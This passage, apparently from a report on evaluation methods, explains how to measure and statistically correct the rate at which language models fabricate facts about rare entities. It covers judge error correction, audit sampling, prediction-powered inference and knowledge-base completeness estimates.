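In May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records, though it listed two papers by "Elara Voss", an invented name common in the output of GPT models. OpenAlex may be more exposed. According to its documentation page *xpac*, OpenAlex added more than 190 million works in November 2025, including everything in DataCite. It excludes these works from search results by default because their data is generally of lower quality. A tester looking for rare papers has good reason to include them, but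 would then be more likely to pick up false records.

Google Scholar has a different weakness, which Aaron Tay describes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. It can create an entry for a paper that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Tay gives the example of a non-existent paper with 43 citations, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, also traced a reference in a published paper to a Google Scholar entry for a paper that does not exist. OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear not to create such entries, but they may attach an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title.

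Zhao and colleagues audited 111 million references and found that the share with a Google Scholar entry but no identifiable publication had risen steeply since 2024. Review removes few invented references before publication. When the researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn these invented references from the papers they train on. Tay doubts that older human errors have had this effect, because they make up a tiny part of the training text. Neither tested this directly. The earlier studies of rarity suggest that a model would seldom memorise an invented reference that appears once or twice, but might well learn one that dozens of papers have copied.

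Model-written values can also raise the measured fabrication rate. Suppose an editor asks a model for the Tarnholt Museum's missing founding year and enters its wrong answer, 1934, in Wikidata. Another model that correctly answers 1921 would then appear to fabricate, while a model closely related to the first might repeat 1934 and be marked correct. Li found that when two versions of the same underlying model both gave wrong answers about rare facts, their answers were identical 30% to 55% of the time, far more often than for unrelated models.

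Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that a new guideline bars model-generated content from new and existing Wikipedia articles but lets editors use models to suggest refinements to their own writing. The guideline covers articles, whereas most catalogue values are single dates or names, which carry no trace of a model's writing style.

### When models help to make the test

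Incompressible Knowledge Probes assigns each question to a tier based on the weakest model that could answer it. Li used six models, from the small Qwen 2.5 0.5B to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and put a question in the seventh tier if all six failed. Li also dropped about 15% of candidate questions because a stronger model had failed where a weaker one had succeeded.

Together, these rules almost completely determine Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. As the strongest of the six models, it must have answered every question in the first six tiers correctly and every question in the seventh incorrectly when Li sorted them. Its average over the seven tiers would then be 6/7, or 86%, regardless of how much it knows. In the final results, it scored 90% in the sixth tier instead of 100%, perhaps because models do not always give the same answer twice. GPT-5.5 scored 67% in that tier.

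The advantage does not cancel out across the two hardest tiers. Suppose Models X and Y can each correctly answer 200 of 1,000 questions about obscure facts, and 120 of these are the same. A tester puts the 200 questions that X can answer in one tier, and a random 200 of the 800 it cannot answer in a harder one. Y can answer 80 of those 800, or 10%, so it should answer about 20 of the 200 in the harder tier. Across both tiers, Y should answer about 140 questions and X should answer 200, even though each can answer 200 of the original 1,000.

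| Correct answers | All 1,000 facts | Tier of facts X knows | Tier of facts X does not know | Both tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Model Y | 20% | 60% | 10% | 35% |

If neither model abstains, X appears to fabricate on 50% of the questions and Y on 65%, although both have a true rate of 80%. X's measured rate also jumps from 0% to 100% between the two tiers, but this jump doesn't show how rarity affects fabrication.

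Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of the size estimates for this reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro remains, and its score may be slightly inflated too, because models from the same developer tend to get the same rare facts right. The other five sorting models are among the 93 that Li used to relate accuracy to size. Predicting each model's size from the other 92 worked almost as well, but Li had still used all six sorting models to assign questions to tiers.

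GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 checked its answers, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded the responses. Using GPT-5 probably had little effect on comparisons between large models, because 318 of its questions are in the two easiest tiers, where such models get almost everything right. A grader from the same family as a tested model has little room to favour it when comparing two years, but more when judging whether details about a researcher are genuine.

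Calderon and colleagues relied more heavily on one model, using Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose the facts in WikiProfile, write the questions and grade the answers. The 13 models they tested included Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. GPT-5 also stored at least 95% of the facts, so the results show no sign of a large advantage for Gemini. A second set of questions, written and graded by a model from another developer, would be a stronger check.

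### What the remedies cost

Keeping questions private prevents developers from training on published copies, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. Sturb and LawrenceC could flag faulty questions in Li's test only because they could read them. The questions also don't stay fully private, because testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer's servers.

Testing on a fresh sample of entities is a more transparent way to deal with leaked questions. If a model does much better on the published questions than on new ones about equally obscure entities of the same types, it has probably trained on the published ones. Li estimates that generating a new set takes a few hours of computing, but this excludes most of the work, which is checking the questions and replacing faulty ones. A fresh sample from Wikidata also doesn't address mistakes that models have learned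 from Wikidata.

Another option is to use records created after the model's training text ends. The model cannot have read these records, but it may have read the same facts elsewhere. If a volunteer adds the Tarnholt Museum to Wikidata in late 2026, the museum's own website may have given its founding year for decades. New records are also likely to cover obscure entities, since editors tend to add famous ones first, so a higher fabrication rate could just reflect rarity. Some new records will also be false. The Zenodo papers show why testers should check when a DOI was registered, not only the publication date that the uploader entered.

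Choosing new entities creates a different problem. A museum that opened after the training text ends may have a million page views, yet the model cannot have learned its opening year and can only guess or abstain. A test that grouped museums by page views would count these guesses as fabrications about a popular entity. In Li's test, recognition was low for entities founded since 2000, which suggests that even those that opened some years before the cutoff may be at a disadvantage. To separate the effects of recency and rarity, testers can compare old and new entities within each popularity band, or ask the same questions of two similar models whose training text ends at different dates.

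Researchers can avoid catalogues by training a model on an invented world, as Miao and Kearns did with invented biographies. They then know every true fact and exactly how often the model has read it. But this requires training a model, usually a small one, and invented biographies lack the namesakes, conflicting sources and uneven coverage that make real entities difficult. The results can explain why fabrication happens, but they do not measure how often a commercial model fabricates facts about real museums.

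Finally, testers can turn off search so that a model cannot look up answers during the test, but with a commercial model they have to trust that the setting works. Li argues that hidden search is unlikely because no model scored above about 28% in the hardest tier, where a search would answer many of the questions. This is reasonable evidence against routine searching, but not occasional searching. Results obtained with search off also do not apply to products that use it, and search has errors of its own. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT about the non-existent paper with 43 citations and got a firm answer that the paper was real, with a reference to a web page that had cited it.

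## How can a measured rate be corrected for errors and gaps?

Wrong gold answers, ambiguous questions and faulty judging all distort a measured fabrication rate. Checking a sample of the answers by hand lets the tester estimate how often the test mislabels answers and correct the rate.

### The correction formula

Among the questions that a model answered, let p be the share of answers that the test marks false, and f the share that really are false. Let s be the chance that the test marks a false answer as false, and q the chance that it marks a correct answer as false. Wrong gold answers raise q, and a model that repeats the catalogue's mistakes lowers s.

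The answers marked false consist of false answers that the test caught, which make up f × s of the total, and correct answers that it mislabelled, which make up (1 − f) × q. So:

p = fs + (1 − f)q

Subtracting q from both sides gives p − q = f(s − q), and therefore:

f = (p − q)/(s − q)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that grade other models, which gives a rate per answer.

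Suppose that s is 0.95 for every group of entities, and that a test marks 10% of answers about popular entities and 30% of answers about rare ones as false:

| | Marked false (p) | Correct answers marked false (q) | Really false (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular entities | 10% | 2% | 8.6% |
| Rare entities, poor catalogue | 30% | 25% | 7.1% |
| Rare entities, better catalogue | 30% | 10% | 23.5% |

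With the poor catalogue, about 71 of every 1,000 answers about rare entities are false. The test marks 68 of them as false, along with 232 of the 929 correct answers. The apparent threefold rise disappears, because it came from the catalogue being worse for rare entities. With the better catalogue, the rise remains, and the model fabricates 2.7 times as often about rare entities as about popular ones. The measured rates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires estimating q. The value of q will also vary with the property, since Li found far more faults in questions about headquarters than in questions about river mouths.

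### When the correction fails

If s equals q, the test is equally likely to mark a correct answer and a false answer as false, so its labels give no information about which answers are false, and the formula divides by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula and assumes that s is greater than q.

The correction becomes unreliable well before s and q are equal, because dividing by a small difference between them magnifies any error in q. For the rare entities with the poor catalogue, f is 7.1% if q is 25%, 13.3% if q is 20%, and zero if q is 30%. A q above 30% would give a negative rate, which is impossible, so the estimates of s and q would not fit these answers.

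The correction also fails if s and q were measured on a different kind of answer from those being graded. Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, so one set of error rates would work for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when this assumption is false. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a difference between s and q of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

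Gemma was 12.7 points behind according to the judge's raw labels. Correcting both models' rates with the same error rates made the estimate less accurate, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. Using each model's own error rates avoided this confident but wrong result, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

A study that measured s and q on famous museums and applied them to obscure ones would run the same risk. Checking that s − q is similar in both groups helps but doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in s − q between the two models, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind even though the models were almost equally accurate.

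### Auditing a random sample

Each popularity band therefore needs its own audit, with random samples of the answers marked correct as well as those marked false. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers about rare entities, and an auditor who cannot see the test's labels checks 100 of each kind:

| | All answers | Checked | Found false | Estimated false answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked false | 3,000 | 100 | 75 | 2,250 |
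| Marked correct | 7,000 | 100 | 2 | 140 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 77 | 2,390 |

The estimated rate is 23.9%. An auditor who checked only the answers marked false would have missed the other 140.

The same table gives s as 2,250/2,390, or 0.94, and q as 750/7,610, or 0.10. Putting the unrounded values into the formula gives 23.9% again, so the tester does not need the formula for this set of answers. The formula becomes useful when the tester uses the same questions and judge on another model and a new audit is too expensive, provided that the error rates are the same for that model.

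Calculating s and q from the audit counts alone gives the wrong corrected rate, because the auditor checked one in 30 of the answers marked false but only one in 70 of those marked correct. Of the 77 answers the auditor found false, the test had marked 75 as false, which would give an s of 0.97. Of the 123 the auditor found correct, the test had marked 25 as false, which would give a q of 0.20. With these values, the formula gives 12.6%, about half the right figure.

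The same problem affects the LLMpedia audit described earlier. Saeed and Razniewski argued that the audit's disagreements largely cancelled out, but each mistaken "unverifiable" verdict represents about 25 times as many claims as each mistaken "contradicted" one.

### How many answers to check

The uncertainty in the 23.9% comes almost entirely from the audit. Let a be the share found false among the checked answers marked false (0.75), b the share found false among those marked correct (0.02), and n the number checked of each kind. The 95% margin of error is approximately:

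1.96 × √[(p² × a(1 − a) + (1 − p)² × b(1 − b))/n]

With n = 100, the margin is 3.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from 20.7% to 27.1%. A margin of 2 points would take about 254 checks of each kind. The approximation is rough when b is based on only two cases, and a larger sample of the answers marked correct would make it more reliable. If the auditor had checked 200 answers at random and ignored the test's labels, the margin would have been 5.9 points. Reaching 3.2 points that way would take almost 700 checks.

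If s and q come from a separate audit, the interval must also allow for the uncertainty in both. For a test of N answers and an audit of m₁ false and m₂ correct answers, the formula that Lee and colleagues use becomes, in the letters used here:

Variance of f ≈ [p(1 − p)/N + f² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − f)² × q(1 − q)/m₂] ÷ (s − q)²

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also adjust slightly for small audits. In their simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the judge's raw labels almost never did.

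Applied to the three invented cases, with 10,000 answers in each band and an audit of 100 false and 100 correct answers, the formula gives these intervals:

| | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Popular entities | 8.6% | 5.8–11.4% |
| Rare entities, poor catalogue | 7.1% | 0–18.5% |
| Rare entities, better catalogue | 23.5% | 18.0–29.1% |

With the better catalogue, the model clearly fabricates more often about rare entities than about popular ones. With the poor one, it might fabricate anywhere from half as often to twice as often about the rare entities. Narrowing the margin to 3 points would take about 90 checks of each kind for the popular entities and about 1,700 for the rare ones with the poor catalogue. Nearly all of the extra checks would go towards estimating q, so it may take less work to drop the least reliable properties or correct their gold answers first.

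These calculations treat every answer as independent. If a test asks several questions about each museum, one ambiguous name can affect all the answers about that museum, and the true margin of error is wider. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles a similar problem by resampling. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers made the same point, and estimated its error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs. They then drew 82 papers at random with replacement, randomly varied the error rates, and recalculated the corrected rate, repeating the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A tester could resample museums in the same way.

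### Combining many automatic labels with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is another way to use an audit without needing s or q. It takes the judge's rate for all the answers and adds the average difference between the human and automatic labels in a random audit. For example, suppose the judge marks 30% of all answers false. If it marks 32% of the audited answers false and a human marks 26% of them false, the estimate is 30 + (26 − 32), or 24%.

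A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight if its labels agree poorly with the human ones. It starts from the human figure of 26% and subtracts a fraction of the 2-point difference between the judge's two rates, 30% and 32%. A fraction of one gives 24% again, one half gives 25%, and zero gives 26%, the human figure alone. A bad judge therefore makes the estimate less precise, but PPI++ does not magnify errors the way dividing by s − q does.

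Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. How much it improves on human labels alone depends on the judge. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, added judgments from Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 human annotations of search results and cut the standard error by 21%, about as much as 18 more human annotations would have.

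Prediction-powered inference requires the audited answers to resemble the rest. Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if the true fabrication rate differs between the two groups, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction still works as long as s and q are unchanged. Neither method is reliable if a tester audits popular entities and applies the result to rare ones, because both the fabrication rate and the catalogue's quality are likely to differ.

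In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) apply the correction within separate groups and then combine the results, weighting each group by its size. They point out that a correct answer may be easy for a judge to confirm when it appears in Wikipedia, but a false one may be hard to refute when a search returns nothing relevant. Popularity bands are natural groups for this method, since such searches probably fail more often for rare entities.

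Much of the benefit comes from choosing the sample well. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten groups by the judge's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels with matching weights. In their main comparisons, adding the best fixed correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Using early human labels to decide which answers to check next often made the estimates for question-answering systems more accurate, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. A tester with a small budget should probably start with the simpler proportional sampling.

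### Limits when some answers cannot be checked

All these methods assume that the auditor can find out whether an answer is true, which is hardest for rare entities. Suppose the auditor of another 10,000 answers, again with 3,000 marked false, cannot settle 25 of the 200 cases:

| | Found false | Found correct | Unsettled | Possible share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 marked false | 65 | 20 | 15 | 65–80% |
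| 100 marked correct | 2 | 88 | 10 | 2–12% |

The rate is 20.9% (0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 2%) if every unsettled answer is correct, and 32.4% (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 12%) if every one is false. The ordinary margin of error widens this range further. The range of 1% to 44% for the most distant LLMpedia articles also comes from unsettled answers.

Checking more answers of the same kind would shrink the margin of error but not the distance between the lower and upper limits. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, shows that this distance equals the share of missing outcomes, which is 11.5% here. Only better evidence or a further assumption can narrow it.

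The rate is 24.5% under the common assumption that unsettled answers are false as often as settled ones with the same label. Manski argues that such assumptions are rarely credible outside ideal experiments. Rare entities give a specific reason for doubt, since facts with little evidence online are also the ones that models are least likely to have learned. A weaker assumption, that unsettled answers are false *at least* as often as settled ones, puts the rate between 24.5% and 32.4%. Without that assumption, the wider range still applies.

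The same approach works when the tester knows s and q only roughly. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that limits on a judge's error rates imply limits on the true rate. If p is 30%, s is between 0.90 and 1, and q is between 0.10 and 0.25, then f is between 6.7% and 25%. That range includes the 8.6% for popular entities, so the tester could not conclude that rarity increases fabrication.

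### Estimating what the catalogue lacks

Even a perfectly corrected rate covers only entities in the catalogue. To judge how far it applies beyond them, a tester needs to know how many entities are missing. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a pond. In an example from Razniewski and colleagues, a biologist marks seven fish, releases them, and later finds marks on 40% of a second catch. If the marked fish are also 40% of the whole population, the pond holds about 17.

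For museums, a printed guidebook could serve as the second sample. If Wikidata lists 600 of a country's museums, including 120 of the 200 in the guidebook, then it covers about 60% of the country's museums, and the country has about 1,000. This assumes that museums in Wikidata are no more likely than others to be in the guidebook. In practice, famous museums are more likely to appear in both, so the estimate of Wikidata's coverage is too high.

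*Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs* (Luggen, Difallah and colleagues, 2019) uses Wikidata's edit history instead of a second list. It counts each month in which an edit mentions an entity as one observation of that entity. It then estimates the total number of entities with the Good–Turing method described earlier, dividing the number of recorded entities by one minus the share of observations that come from entities seen only once. If 900 museums are recorded and 10% of observations come from museums seen only once, the estimate is 1,000 museums.

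The researchers compared several versions of this method with outside counts. The last column below is calculated from the average gap they published between the Good–Turing estimate and the number of records:

| Type of entity | In Wikidata, 2018 | Outside count | Good–Turing estimate, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech municipalities | 6,256 | 6,258 | 6,257 |
| Skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 4,700 |
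| Hospitals | 10,215 | 12,090 | 11,000 |
| Mexican cathedrals | 63 | 93 | 64 |
| Mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 589,000 |

The method correctly estimated that the Czech list was complete and came close for skyscrapers, but it missed nearly all of the 30 absent cathedrals. It assumes that every entity is equally likely to appear in an edit, but an obscure cathedral may never be edited. Bulk imports make the method overestimate how many entities are missing, because they add many that appear only once. The outside counts are uncertain too, especially for mountains. Estimates like these are better for identifying incomplete types, which in this study included local museums, than for measuring how much is missing.

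A coverage estimate puts bounds on the overall fabrication rate, even when the rate for the missing entities is unknown. If a catalogue covers 60% of museums and the model's rate for those is 30%, the rate for all museums lies between 18%, if the model never fabricates facts about the missing ones, and 58%, if it always does. Checking a small sample of museums without records by hand would narrow that range much more than refining the coverage estimate.

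To detect missing statements, Galárraga and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a record lists every value of a property. It uses clues such as how many statements the record has and whether the list has changed between versions of the database. The predictions were accurate for nine of the ten properties tested, but not for spouses. A judge could count an unlisted value as false only where such a program predicts that the list is complete, and mark other unlisted values as unverifiable.

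### What a report should state

Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates, how the researchers estimated them, and what kinds of chance variation the intervals cover. For a study of rare entities, readers need the following to recompute the rate:

- the model version, the exact prompt, and whether search was on;
- the catalogue and its date, the measure of rarity and its cutoffs, and how many entities the researchers removed at each step;
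- the number of correct, wrong, partly correct, abstaining and unverifiable responses in each popularity band, and the denominator of every rate;
- the judge and the rule for matching answers;
- for each band, how the researchers drew the audit sample, what evidence they used, and how many answers with each label they found false, correct or impossible to settle;
- the correction formula, the corrected rate with its interval, and the lower and upper limits if some answers remain unsettled;
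- the questions, gold answers and raw responses, or a random sample of them if the questions must stay private.
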